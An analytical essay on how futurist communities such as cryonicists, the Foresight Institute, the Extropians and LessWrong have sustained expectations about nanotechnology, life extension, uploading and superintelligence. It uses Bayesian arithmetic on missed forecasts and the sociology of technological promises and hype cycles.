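# How futurist communities sustain expectations through decades without confirming evidence

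## The communities, what they expected, and what counts as evidence

Transhumanism is a movement that seeks to overcome human biological limits through technology. Jeffrey (2025), in a dissertation at York University in Toronto, counts as transhumanists those who take seriously radical life extension, a "post-human" condition and machines of human or superhuman intelligence. The movement grew out of small, mostly American groups that formed from the 1960s onward. Their members paid dues, signed contracts, founded institutes and sometimes chose careers in anticipation of technologies that nobody had built. When people share a statement about a future technology and act on it in the present, sociologists of technology call that statement an expectation.

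Most of these technologies still do not exist. The exception is machine intelligence, which has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. This mixed record makes the groups useful for studying how an expectation survives a long wait. It also makes them easy to misjudge, because the judgment depends on which expectation one examines. Understanding these groups has some practical importance, because the study of dangerous AI grew partly out of the same mailing lists.

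### From cryonics to LessWrong

The oldest of the groups is centred on cryonics, the practice of storing the newly dead at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in 1962 with *The Prospect of Immortality*. He argued that medicine would one day repair both the damage done by freezing and whatever had killed the patient. Few people signed up. Two early organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw. Two founded in the 1970s, Alcor (1972) and the Cryonics Institute (1976), lasted.

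In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book on molecular nanotechnology, his name for machines that would build objects by placing molecules precisely. That year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to promote the idea. The institute's history, *Part I*, describes how it gathered a following through a research conference in Palo Alto in 1989, prizes for chemists and physicists, and yearly gatherings for "Senior Associates", who pledged five years of support.

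The Extropians brought these interests together. Max More, a philosophy student from Bristol who had moved to California, and his friend Tom Morrow printed fifty copies of the first *Extropy* magazine in 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several members. An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The group meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and its politics were strongly libertarian. In 1995 it had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on the list, according to *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a report for the *Observer*. The group was small but wrote a lot, and a searchable archive, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds about 256,000 messages from twenty years. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association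 as a more academic and politically broader home for the same ideas.

One young Extropian, Eliezer Yudkowsky, cared mainly about the Singularity, the point at which artificial intelligence first exceeds human intelligence. In April 1999 he set up a separate list for people who wanted to bring it about. In the announcement (Yudkowsky, 1999, in *LIST*), he called the Extropians list "the original parent" and repeated a complaint that its members talked too little about what to do now and lacked the means to do anything. He wrote that the new list would relax its standards for "any random millionaire" with a slight interest.

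Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, covers the events that followed. Another mailing list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), started in February 2000 for the ideas that most people would find hardest to take in. In July, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the stated purpose of creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, attracted the investor Peter Thiel as a donor soon after, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there at length on rationality and used those posts in 2009 to start LessWrong, a community website that the institute openly valued as a place to recruit. According to the EA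 Forum, LessWrong had declined badly by 2015 and recovered after a relaunch in late 2017.

The same people appear in several of these communities. Max More had signed up with Alcor while at Oxford, the first person in Europe to do so, and McClellan found that many other Extropians had also come to the movement through cryonics. Hanson was one of the main thinkers of *Extropy* magazine more than a decade before *Overcoming Bias*. Drexler, whom Goertzel lists among the well-known names behind the Extropians, later worked on AI risk at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, according to the EA Forum's page *Eric Drexler*. Despite his criticism, Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007. The first post on Foresight's blog, in May 2000, announced a new version of Yudkowsky's "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he had rushed to finish in time for a Foresight gathering.

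In a memoir on LessWrong, *my recollection of how this all got started*, a member recalls joining the Extropians list in the late 1990s, "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved", then following Yudkowsky to SL4 and eventually to LessWrong. The member wrote it more than twenty years later and admits to being unsure who was on which list, so the famous names it mentions are weak evidence, but the route it describes agrees with the dated documents. *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) also connects these interests, studying cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence as projects of one transhumanist tradition running from the 1960s.

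The continuity has limits. The memoir also describes new people appearing once LessWrong opened, and someone who came in 2010 to read about cognitive biases may never have expected nanobots to arrive.

### What they expected

Drexler originally expected the development of assemblers, microscopic machines able to "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to ...". They would copy themselves until there were enough of them to make large objects. Later analysis, by Drexler among others, showed that swarms of tiny replicators were an inefficient way to manufacture anything, and the proposal became a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven that would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished goods. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed the subject, Drexler told its staff that his proposal did not include a universal assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley and the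 physicist Richard Jones were among the critics of the idea; Drexler replied that they had misunderstood it. Anyone checking this expectation must first establish which version they are testing.

Radical life extension depended on the same machines, which were expected to work inside cells, repairing damage molecule by molecule and making ageing optional. Cryonic revival depended on them too, since a patient frozen today needs a medicine that can undo the freezing. Foresight's history connects cryonics to future medicine in the same way: if that medicine will cure people who are dying now, there is a reason to preserve them. The expectations were therefore never independent, and a long delay in nanotechnology pushed back life extension and cryonic revival as well.

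Uploading meant moving a human mind into a computer. In the usual account, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out its network of neurons, and run a model of that network on a powerful machine. The person would then live as software, with memories intact. One Extropian told McClellan about wanting several bodies and several copies.

Superintelligence had the oldest definition. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky's version began with a "seed AI", a program of moderate ability that could rewrite its own code. Goertzel explains that Yudkowsky regarded it as a short cut, because a mind smarter than ours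 could work out nanotechnology and life extension for us. People who accepted this were waiting for one invention that would deliver the rest, so thirty years without an assembler mattered much less to them.

The same circle also expected that AI might cause human extinction, though this expectation became prominent later. The memoir describes long arguments on SL4 over whether a machine with general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. A common premise of the case for danger is the "orthogonality thesis", which *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises as the claim that rationality and morality are independent, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and still lack any concern for people. The expectation of possible extinction has since spread beyond mailing lists. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024)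 quotes a statement, endorsed by AI experts and public figures, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%.

### Possible, soon, and good

The novelist Vernor Vinge opened *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by predicting that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. This prediction combines three claims, that superhuman intelligence is possible, that it will come by a certain time, and that it will have a certain effect on us. Each claim needs different evidence, and much confusion about futurist communities comes from treating evidence for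 one as evidence for another.

Arguments about possibility draw on physics and on existing examples. Foresight points to proteins, which are working molecular machines. They prove that some molecular machines can exist, but not that a machine can build whatever its owner specifies out of diamond, and the dispute with the critics was largely about that gap. A claim that something is possible also has no date, so waiting alone can never refute it. Foresight's history expresses confidence that important technologies will eventually reach the limits set by physical law, but says that nobody can confidently predict how, when or at what cost.

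A claim about when something will happen can be checked once the date passes. It can be badly wrong without showing that the thing is impossible. This is convenient for believers, who are often right about the possibility. Human flight was possible throughout the centuries in which people failed at it.

Whether the result will be good or disastrous is also a separate question, as Yudkowsky's history shows. In 1999 the aim of his list was to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible", and it excluded discussion of "whether a future is desirable in principle". Some time between 2000 and 2003, according to Timelines, he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, though he still believed one could be built. Nobody had built one, so he changed his mind because of arguments rather than the behaviour of any system. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential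 Threat* finds that visions of the posthuman future in the wider movement also range from utopia to catastrophe.

### Four ways to lack confirmation

"Without confirming evidence" can describe at least four situations, and they deserve different responses.

Some predicted events are not yet due. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expected mind uploading to be possible by 2030 and the Singularity to occur by 2045. The lack of confirming evidence so far therefore counts only slightly against these predictions.

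A predicted event may be overdue, which is failed prophecy in the ordinary sense. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 without a machine that surpassed people in every field. His wording is slightly open to interpretation, since he spoke of the "means" to create such a machine, but the human era had certainly not ended.

The only available evidence may be precursors to the expected technology. *Mechanosynthesis*, a survey of laboratory work as of mid-2026, reports that researchers can remove selected atoms from a surface, deposit carbon fragments at chosen sites and form carbon-carbon bonds by repeated mechanical operations. It also says that none of this amounts to an assembler or a medical nanorobot. Precursors are evidence because building an assembler would require something like them, but researchers could get the same results even if the work never led to an assembler. The Foresight Institute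 set a clearer test in 1996, when it offered $250,000 for a working nanoscale robotic arm and computing device. It still listed the prize as unclaimed in 2025.

Finally, an expectation may be uncheckable for now because nothing anyone is likely to observe would count for or against it. Cryonics has no set date for revival, so another year without one is consistent with what members expect. Thawing rules out revival only for the patient who thawed. Even an apparently successful upload wouldn't confirm that the person had survived, because the computer copy would presumably report surviving the transfer even if the original person had simply died. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, and someone who gives extinction a 10% chance in a decade also gives a 90% chance that the decade passes safely.

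The table applies these labels to the expectations as they stand in December 2026.

| Expectation | Where it stands | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblers or nanofactories | None exist; laboratories can place some atoms and small fragments | Precursors only |
| Radical life extension | No treatment halts human ageing; the record lifespan of 122 years dates from 1997 | Precursors only; some dates not yet due |
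| Cryonic revival | Nobody has revived a patient | Uncheckable for now |
| Uploading | Nobody has uploaded a human mind; researchers have mapped the wiring of small animal brains | Precursors only; survival of the person uncheckable |
| Superintelligence | AI produces new research mathematics; no system surpasses people at everything | Strong partial confirmation; some dates overdue, others not yet due |
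| Extinction caused by AI | Has not happened | Not yet due; hard to check in advance |

From the publication of *Engines of Creation* until about 2012, believers in superintelligence had much weaker evidence than they have now. They could point to computer chips, whose power doubled every couple of years, and to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and even with faster chips, nobody knew how to write a general intelligence. The community's own efforts also produced little. The Singularity Institute launched a programming language called Flare in 2001 to help build a superhuman AI, and cancelled it in 2003. In 2010, a sceptic could have said, more or less correctly, that the community had waited decades for thinking machines on the basis of arguments and hardware trends.

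In 2012 a neural network trained at the University of Toronto won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The same general approach, training large networks on large amounts of data, spread over the following years to language, programming and mathematics. The date 2012 is partly a convenient choice, since few people saw then how far the method would go, and a strict judge might prefer a date nearer 2020. By the autumn of 2026 the choice hardly mattered. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts produced with its AI. Klainerman cites several reactions, including a *Le Monde* headline quoting the complaint "They have annihilated my field of research".

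So the old description no longer fits people who expected very capable machines, though it still fits those waiting for molecular assemblers or for the revival of people frozen after death. It partly fits those who expect machines to cause human extinction. The objection that machines would never be capable enough to threaten anybody has lost most of its force, but a mathematical proof, however good, is not evidence that such machines would turn on us or push us aside.

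## How much a missed date should change a belief

Vinge's deadline passed, and Foresight's nanotechnology prize went unclaimed. Whatever psychological reasons people have for holding on after such disappointments, there is also a question of how far they ought to change their minds. Probability theory answers it with Bayes' rule. In words, evidence favours whichever hypothesis made that evidence more likely, and what a person should believe afterwards depends both on this and on what they believed before. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

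odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if its rival is true)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a red button whose behavior was set by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound. If it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Someone presses the button and hears nothing. Silence had a 20% chance under heads and a 99% chance under tails, so even odds on heads fall to 0.20 to 1, a probability of 17% (0.20/1.20). The next press has a 14% chance of making a sound, down from 40.5% for the first.

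### Thirty empty years

Each year that a predicted technology fails to arrive is some evidence that it never will. Suppose a person gives 50% to "it will never come" and 50% to "it comes at a constant yearly chance", with a median wait of 20 years. Under the second hypothesis, the chance that the technology is still missing halves every 20 years, so the chance of 30 years without it is 0.5 to the power of 1.5, or 0.354. Under the first hypothesis, 30 years without the technology are certain. After those 30 years, the odds that it will come fall from 1 to 0.354, which lowers the probability from 50% to 26%.

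The result depends heavily on what the believer had expected:

| Expected wait, if it comes at all | Yearly chance | Chance of 30 empty years | Belief that it will come, after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 100 years | 0.7% | 0.5^(30/100) = 0.812 | 0.812 ÷ 1.812 = 45% |
| Median of 20 years | 3.4% | 0.5^(30/20) = 0.354 | 0.354 ÷ 1.354 = 26% |
| 90% chance within 20 years | 10.9% | 0.1^(30/20) = 0.032 | 0.032 ÷ 1.032 = 3% |

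After 30 years without the technology, someone who expected a long wait has hardly any reason to reconsider, while someone who said it would arrive within 20 years should have almost given up. If both still believe, an outsider can't tell which one is being stubborn without knowing what each originally predicted.

The starting belief matters too. A person who began 99% confident in a belief that implied a 90% chance of the event within 20 years would still be 76% confident after 30 years without it. The arithmetic is correct, but the dispute then becomes whether anything justified the 99%.

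Real believers also consider more than two hypotheses. Suppose a person gives equal probability to three: the technology will never come, its median arrival time is 100 years, or it has a 90% chance of arriving within 20 years. After 30 years without the technology, the probability of the 20-year hypothesis has fallen from 33% to 2%, but that of the 100-year hypothesis has risen to 44%, and the total probability that the technology will come has fallen only from 67% to 46%. "We were wrong about the date but right about the technology" can therefore be a good reply to a missed date, but only if the person gave the slower hypothesis real weight beforehand, rather than inventing it afterward to protect the belief from the evidence.

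### Always twenty years away

If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, the probability of k more years without it is (1 − p)^k, however many years have already passed. A believer with a 20-year median could therefore have said "about 20 years away" in 1980, 2000 and 2020 without contradiction. AI predictions tend to fall 15 to 25 years ahead, according to *How We're Predicting AI*. This pattern alone doesn't prove bad faith, though people often treat it as proof.

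A LessWrong commenter compared fusion power, which is always said to be 25 years away, to an atom of promethium-145. Half of any batch of these atoms decays in 17.7 years, so a single atom takes about 25 years to decay on average. An atom that has lasted a century still has an average of 25 years left.

The comparison is sound but leaves out most of what makes technology forecasts doubtful. Physicists know the half-life because they can measure huge numbers of identical atoms. A technology is invented only once, so nobody knows its yearly chance of arriving, and each year without it is some evidence that the chance is low. Physicists also know that the atom will eventually decay, while the believer in the first example has to allow that the technology may never arrive. The believer can keep saying "20 years away, if it's coming at all", but should grow less confident that it is coming. The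 chance that it arrives within the next 20 years falls from 25% at the start to 13% after 30 years.

Suppose instead that the same person had set an end date, saying that the technology, if possible, would arrive within a century and was equally likely to arrive in any year of it. The 50% probability that it is possible would fall to 41% after 30 years without the technology, 9% after 90 and zero after 100. Someone who makes such a forecast can't keep saying it is "20 years away" and must eventually give up the belief.

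Atoms also make no progress towards decaying, whereas engineers can make progress or fail to, so an observer can check how far they have got as well as how much time has passed.

### Choosing the sign beforehand

A precursor can more than offset decades without the technology. Suppose the believer whose probability has fallen to 26% after 30 years learns of a laboratory result that is ten times as likely if the technology is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 0.354 to 3.54, and the probability rises to about 78%.

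The "ten times" is hard to justify when the sign is chosen after it appears. Suppose there are 20 possible signs, each with a 50% chance of appearing if the technology is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, and that they appear independently. Even if the technology is never coming, one of the 20 will appear on average. An enthusiast who waits for a sign to appear and then treats it as a tenfold precursor will raise the 26% to 78%. But the chance that at least one sign appears is 64% even if the technology is never coming, so knowing only that some sign appeared should raise the 26% to about 36%. If just one of the 20 has appeared, the full record is much worse for the enthusiast, because on average ten should have appeared by now if the technology were coming.

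A believer who names one sign in advance can't do this, and should also become less confident if the sign doesn't appear. With the same numbers, their confidence would fall from 26% to 16%. Foresight's prize was such a sign, but it had no deadline, so it is hard to say how much it should count that the prize went unclaimed.

The same issue came up on LessWrong over fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days or months. *The Curve of Capability*, a post by a self-described AGI researcher, argued against it by claiming that each equal step in capability takes a doubling of resources, with examples from chess programs, the game of Go and rockets. One reader asked whether the author had chosen a wide range of projects before measuring their progress, or had noticed a couple of similar cases and then looked for more. Another asked how the world would look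 different if the author was right, and said an observation named in advance could persuade them. The author insisted that believers in fast takeoff owed an answer to the same question, which seems fair, since sceptics can choose their evidence afterwards as easily as enthusiasts can.

Forecasters can also predict a precursor to a technology instead of the technology itself. MIRI's *New Paper* announced a working paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen tried to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained before human-level AI. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway, which can be checked sooner and more easily than a forecast of take-off.

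### What failure alone can show

Davidson's report is the most careful attempt to work out how much the failure to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should have counted against the belief that it would be built. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth launched AI as a field, and who has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI. He then asks what this person should have believed about AGI in 2021.

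Laplace's rule of succession is one way to estimate how much a missed date should change a belief. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that the rule treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. Laplace first assumed that every value of that chance was equally likely, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next trial after n failures. After 64 failures, the chance is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% for the period to 2036. But the rule also implies that the founders of AI had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

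Davidson therefore starts from a lower chance of success in the first year, based on how long comparable projects have taken. A starting probability of this kind is a "semi-informative prior", since it uses some background knowledge but nothing about how AI systems work. If the first-year chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

where v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. With v = 1 and Davidson's central figure of 1/300, 64 empty years reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The probability of AGI within the following 16 years comes to 4.2%. Without the 64 failures it would have been 5.1%.

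The long wait for AGI should have made very little difference to anyone who had expected it to be hard. "They've been trying for decades and failing" was a weaker argument than it sounded, and a sceptic who wanted a probability near 1% needed another reason to think the problem extremely difficult. The wait did count against optimists. In one calculation in the Open Philanthropy report, a person starts out 20% confident that AGI is impossible. By 2020 that rises to 23% if they had given AGI a 1/300 chance of arriving in the first year, and to 67% if they had given it a 1/10 chance.

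The formula also shows where the comparison with a promethium atom fails. Someone who starts with a median wait of 20 years, but is unsure of the yearly chance as the formula assumes, should expect a median wait of 50 more years after 30 years without the event. Each year of waiting adds a year to the median remaining wait, so the median arrival date moves two years later. Fallenstein and Mennen argued for a similarly shaped forecast, a Pareto distribution, which allows for a very distant arrival. Such a forecast can also give an early arrival a higher probability than a bell curve with the same median, and MIRI quotes their conclusion that short-term strategies deserve much more emphasis.

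Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. When Davidson counts growth in total research effort instead, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%. Counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%. Averaging these versions, and leaving some probability that AGI is impossible, gives 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. If AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

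The 4.6% figure is unsuitable as a forecast now because the method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. By 2026, those capabilities were much better evidence than the number of years since Dartmouth. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's explanation, went further and called the approach "useless", because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson can answer part of this, since replacing years with months changes almost nothing if one fixes the chance of success over, say, the first 20 years and works backwards. Choosing that chance is still a subjective judgment, as Davidson repeatedly admits. The criticism weakens the 8% figure more than the general result, which holds for a wide range of starting points.

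A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested applying its method to "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age. This would need different inputs. Davidson notes that for something like turning lead into gold, one would start counting much earlier and give more weight to impossibility. The forecast also depends on how many problems remain unsolved. After 64 years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success within the next 16 years if one problem remains, 4% if two separate problems remain, and 0.8% if three do. These figures assume that solving one problem reveals nothing about the others, which Davidson calls an aggressive assumption. Still, they suggest why cryonic revival, which needs both good preservation and a way to repair the damage, deserves a longer forecast than either would alone.

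### Small chances and large stakes

A believer can accept this arithmetic and still act as before. The expected value of an action is the probability that it succeeds multiplied by the value of success. A project with one chance in a million of preventing the deaths of eight billion people has an expected value of 8,000 lives. If bad news cuts the chance to one in ten million, the expected value is 800 lives, and the project may still be the best use of a donor's money. Someone paying for cryonics can reason the same way about a small chance of a very long life.

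Holding an expectation for decades without confirming evidence can be reasonable. People insure their houses for 40 years without a fire and don't conclude that they were wrong to do so. But insurers know how often houses burn down, and nobody has comparable records for new technologies or human extinction.

The main objection is that such an argument can become immune to evidence. However small the probability gets, a supporter can offset it by including future generations in the stakes. Experience also provides the least evidence about small risks. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there is no risk of catastrophe and that there is a 1% risk per decade. Fifty years without a catastrophe would lower their belief in the risk only from 50% to 49%. A supporter could therefore go a lifetime without seeing evidence that mattered. So could supporters of many other causes with equally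 large stakes and small chances, including some that would require opposite actions.

One partial answer is to ask how much difference the proposed work would make, since even a large risk doesn't justify funding work that can't reduce it. A commenter on *Can we know what to do about AI?* who doubted MIRI's work said that a convincing case would have to show with high confidence that the risk of extinction was at least 10% without the research, and that the research could reduce it to something like 1%. That confidence would be very hard to get, but the standard does give the two sides some numbers to argue about.

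The objection is weak against someone who, like Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, because ordinary prudence justifies acting on a risk that large. It applies to people who once thought an outcome likely and now defend the same work by saying that even a tiny chance would justify it. They may be right about the work, but they have given up most of their original prediction and should admit it.

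## Theory: how technological promises sustain themselves

Few people revise their beliefs in isolation. A researcher who has begun to doubt a technology may still have a grant, a job and friendships that depend on it, and a donor may take the grant as a sign that experts believe in the technology. Since the early 1990s, some sociologists have studied how such ties form, mostly in companies, laboratories and hospitals. Their field, the sociology of expectations, starts from the idea of performativity, which is that a statement about the future can change what people do and so make itself more or less likely to come true.

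In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a bank that collapses because enough depositors believe it will and withdraw their money. Belief has less power over technology, because it can attract money and engineers but cannot ensure that the machine works.

### From promise to requirement

A promissory expectation, or promise for short, is an expectation that people use to win money, allies or attention before the technology exists. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that such promises turn into requirements. He followed them at three scales: a research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. He found that engineers' urgency often came from a promise, and from the fear that somebody else would fulfil it first, rather than from a problem they had found,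 as is usually assumed.

The development of membranes, thin barriers that filter liquids or gases, shows the steps. Firms and researchers first accepted the promise, meaning that they began to imagine a world where "membrane technology" was an important field and to ask what they should do about it. The promise then became an agenda. At conferences people wanted to know what Shell was planning, what Japan's programmes contained and how far the Californian companies had got, and they chose their own research accordingly. The agenda attracted funding and interested colleagues, which created a protected space where work could go on before it paid for itself. Finally, the promise became a requirement. Once several competitors had programmes, a firm without one seemed to be falling behind, and people talked about missing the boat and about a train that nobody could stop.

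Each participant treated the others' efforts as proof that the field was real. One interviewee applied this even to van Lente's own research, reasoning that if someone from a university was describing the history of membrane technology, it must be worth taking into account. None of this proof came from the membranes themselves. It is reasonable for engineers to rely on other people's judgement, because they can't test everything, but this stops working well when those people are also relying on the engineers' judgement.

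The futurist groups went through similar steps on a smaller scale. Foresight's Senior Associates funded a protected space through five-year pledges. Flare, the Singularity Institute's abandoned programming language, looks like a requirement derived from the promise of superhuman AI, since somebody had to supply the tools for building it. For most of their history, though, these groups lacked the competition that drove the membrane field. No rival company was about to finish an assembler, so members had to create the urgency through their own arguments.

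### Using old promises to support new ones

Sooner or later people notice that a promised technology hasn't arrived. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people who had been through this with xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s genetic engineering seemed about to overcome hyperacute rejection, the immune reaction that quickly destroys a pig organ in a human body. One British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. But other immune barriers remained. Ten years later, researchers, surgeons and regulators all told much the same story of early promise and later disappointment.

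A kidney surgeon and a biotechnology researcher disagreed about what the failure of xenotransplantation meant for stem cells, the new hope. The surgeon, who had worked on xenotransplantation, expected fewer obstacles this time because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do". The researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and blamed the pressure to raise money for the hype in both fields. Brown and Michael call remembering old visions of the future "retrospecting prospects" and using those memories to argue about new ones "prospecting retrospects". Both people remembered the failure, but in the surgeon's argument it made stem cells look better by contrast.

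Futurists could reason the same way. Anyone who accepted Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence would work out nanotechnology for us could treat the slow progress of human chemists as a reason to support AI rather than to doubt ambitious forecasts in general.

Brown and Michael explain who takes which view using the "certainty trough", a concept from Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance. People who produce knowledge tend to be uncertain about it because they have seen how much can go wrong in the laboratory. Opponents of the technology and advocates of rival ones are uncertain too. The most confident people are those in between, who use the knowledge without producing it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, they occupy the trough. As the problems of xenotransplantation became better known, fewer people remained confident and the trough narrowed.

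Scientists who raise money are hard for the model to explain, because they are close to the laboratory and still make confident claims. Brown and Michael answer that these scientists play two roles and can switch from cautious researcher to confident entrepreneur without feeling any contradiction. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, since one can reclassify any confident researcher as an entrepreneur. They also quote few interviews. A stricter test would be to record people's roles before asking about their confidence.

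A founder can profit from a rising share price long before anyone knows whether the product works, while investors and patients bear much of the harm if it fails. *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes how Icelanders, encouraged by their government, bought shares in DeCode, a company that planned to use the nation's genetic records. The shares later lost more than 90% of their value. In a discussion group, people with Parkinson's disease said they kept hearing of breakthroughs that then disappeared from view. One wanted no general announcement of a treatment until it was 12 to 18 months from use.

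### What a long delay does to a promise

Advocates can respond to growing doubts by promising more. Van Lente, as Brown recounts, found that advocates have to defend a technology more strongly as its problems become apparent, until the effort is too great and support suddenly collapses. This happened with xenotransplantation in Britain. The drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as reports leaked that negative findings had been concealed. Supporters could then move to a field whose promises had not yet failed.

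Other promises survive for decades. Joly (2010), in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, describes a "regime" of rules and habits that keeps them going. A promise needs legitimacy, which comes from offering to solve a problem that people already care about. In 2004, for example, an American undersecretary of commerce credited nanotechnology with the potential to feed the hungry, let the blind see, clean up pollution and lengthen life. Given such benefits, he argued, "it would be unethical, in my view, to attempt to halt" progress.

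A promise also needs credibility, which depends on some support from specialists. Promoters can strengthen it by presenting progress as a law of nature. Joly's example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which held partly because chip makers planned and spent to meet it. Futurists who extended such curves to the Singularity were therefore relying on a forecast that other people were working to fulfil, while nobody was working on that scale to build assemblers.

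Promoters of a technology gain legitimacy by stressing its novelty and credibility by stressing experience with it, and these aims conflict. Promoters of genetically modified crops told investors that the technology was a breakthrough, but told worried consumers that farmers had been altering plants for thousands of years. People who heard both claims became distrustful.

Once enough people have invested in an option, it starts to look like a necessity. Research on transgenic plants, for example, drew effort away from other ways of improving farming, and an approach that nobody develops early may never become competitive. Joly admits that nobody can show afterwards whether the neglected approach would have been better. Any community that commits to one approach faces the same uncertainty.

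The fast breeder reactor is the best-documented case of delay in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises* (Joly and Le Renard, 2021). French nuclear scientists returned from a tour of the United States in 1954 convinced that the breeder had the brightest future of any reactor. Ordinary reactors run on a rare form of uranium and leave most of the metal's energy unused. A breeder uses the common form and can produce new fuel as it runs, so it seemed to offer almost inexhaustible electricity.

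France's breeder reactor project went well for twenty years. General de Gaulle opened an experimental reactor, Rapsodie, in 1967, and a larger one, Phénix, reached full power in March 1974. In 1976 the government approved Superphénix, an industrial-scale plant. From that year on, officials concerned with costs expressed doubts in private, while the public promises continued. In January 1980 President Giscard d'Estaing compared France's uranium, if used in breeders, to Saudi Arabia's oil reserves. Before Superphénix was complete, its backers had begun to call it an early prototype, with a cheaper design to follow. In 1994, after seven years of operation and several shutdowns, the government turned it into a research reactor and said breeders might still be necessary in the very long term.

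Joly and Le Renard conclude that a prototype leads people to change the original promise, not just to feel disappointed. Drexler's proposal also changed, from swarms of assemblers to a desktop factory, but without a prototype. Engineers ought to revise a design when they learn something, so such changes aren't automatically suspicious. It matters more whether the new version is easier or harder to prove wrong. Drexler's factory is more specific than "almost anything that the laws of nature allow", which makes it easier to criticise, though it still has no date. By contrast, nobody now working on breeders will live to see the claim "might be necessary in the very long term" refuted.

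### The hype cycle

The best-known model of promise and disappointment is the hype cycle, which the consultancy Gartner has published since the 1990s. InterPARES Trust's *Hype Cycles 2013* reproduces Gartner's description of its five stages. First, a "technology trigger" brings publicity, often before any usable product exists. At the "peak of inflated expectations", there are some successes and many failures. Interest then sinks into a "trough of disillusionment" as experiments fail to deliver. Technologies that survive move up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the product is in ordinary use. Gartner places each technology on this curve, and companies use its position to decide when to invest.

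Researchers have found several faults in Gartner's hype cycle model. In 2010 Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer pointed out that it joins two curves, a hump of excitement and the S-shaped curve that engineers use for a technology's growing maturity. The two curves measure different quantities, so the combined line has no clear unit, and it is hard to say what measurement would show that a technology had been put in the wrong place on it.

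Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared the histories of telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy, and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at less extreme cold than earlier materials needed. The shapes of the three histories varied a lot, which shows that the standard hype curve isn't universal, though three cases can't show how often it occurs. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another, such as hopes for a single treatment and hopes for genetic medicine as a whole. Dedehayir and Steinert, reviewing the hype cycle model in 2016, also found it inaccurate and too simple.

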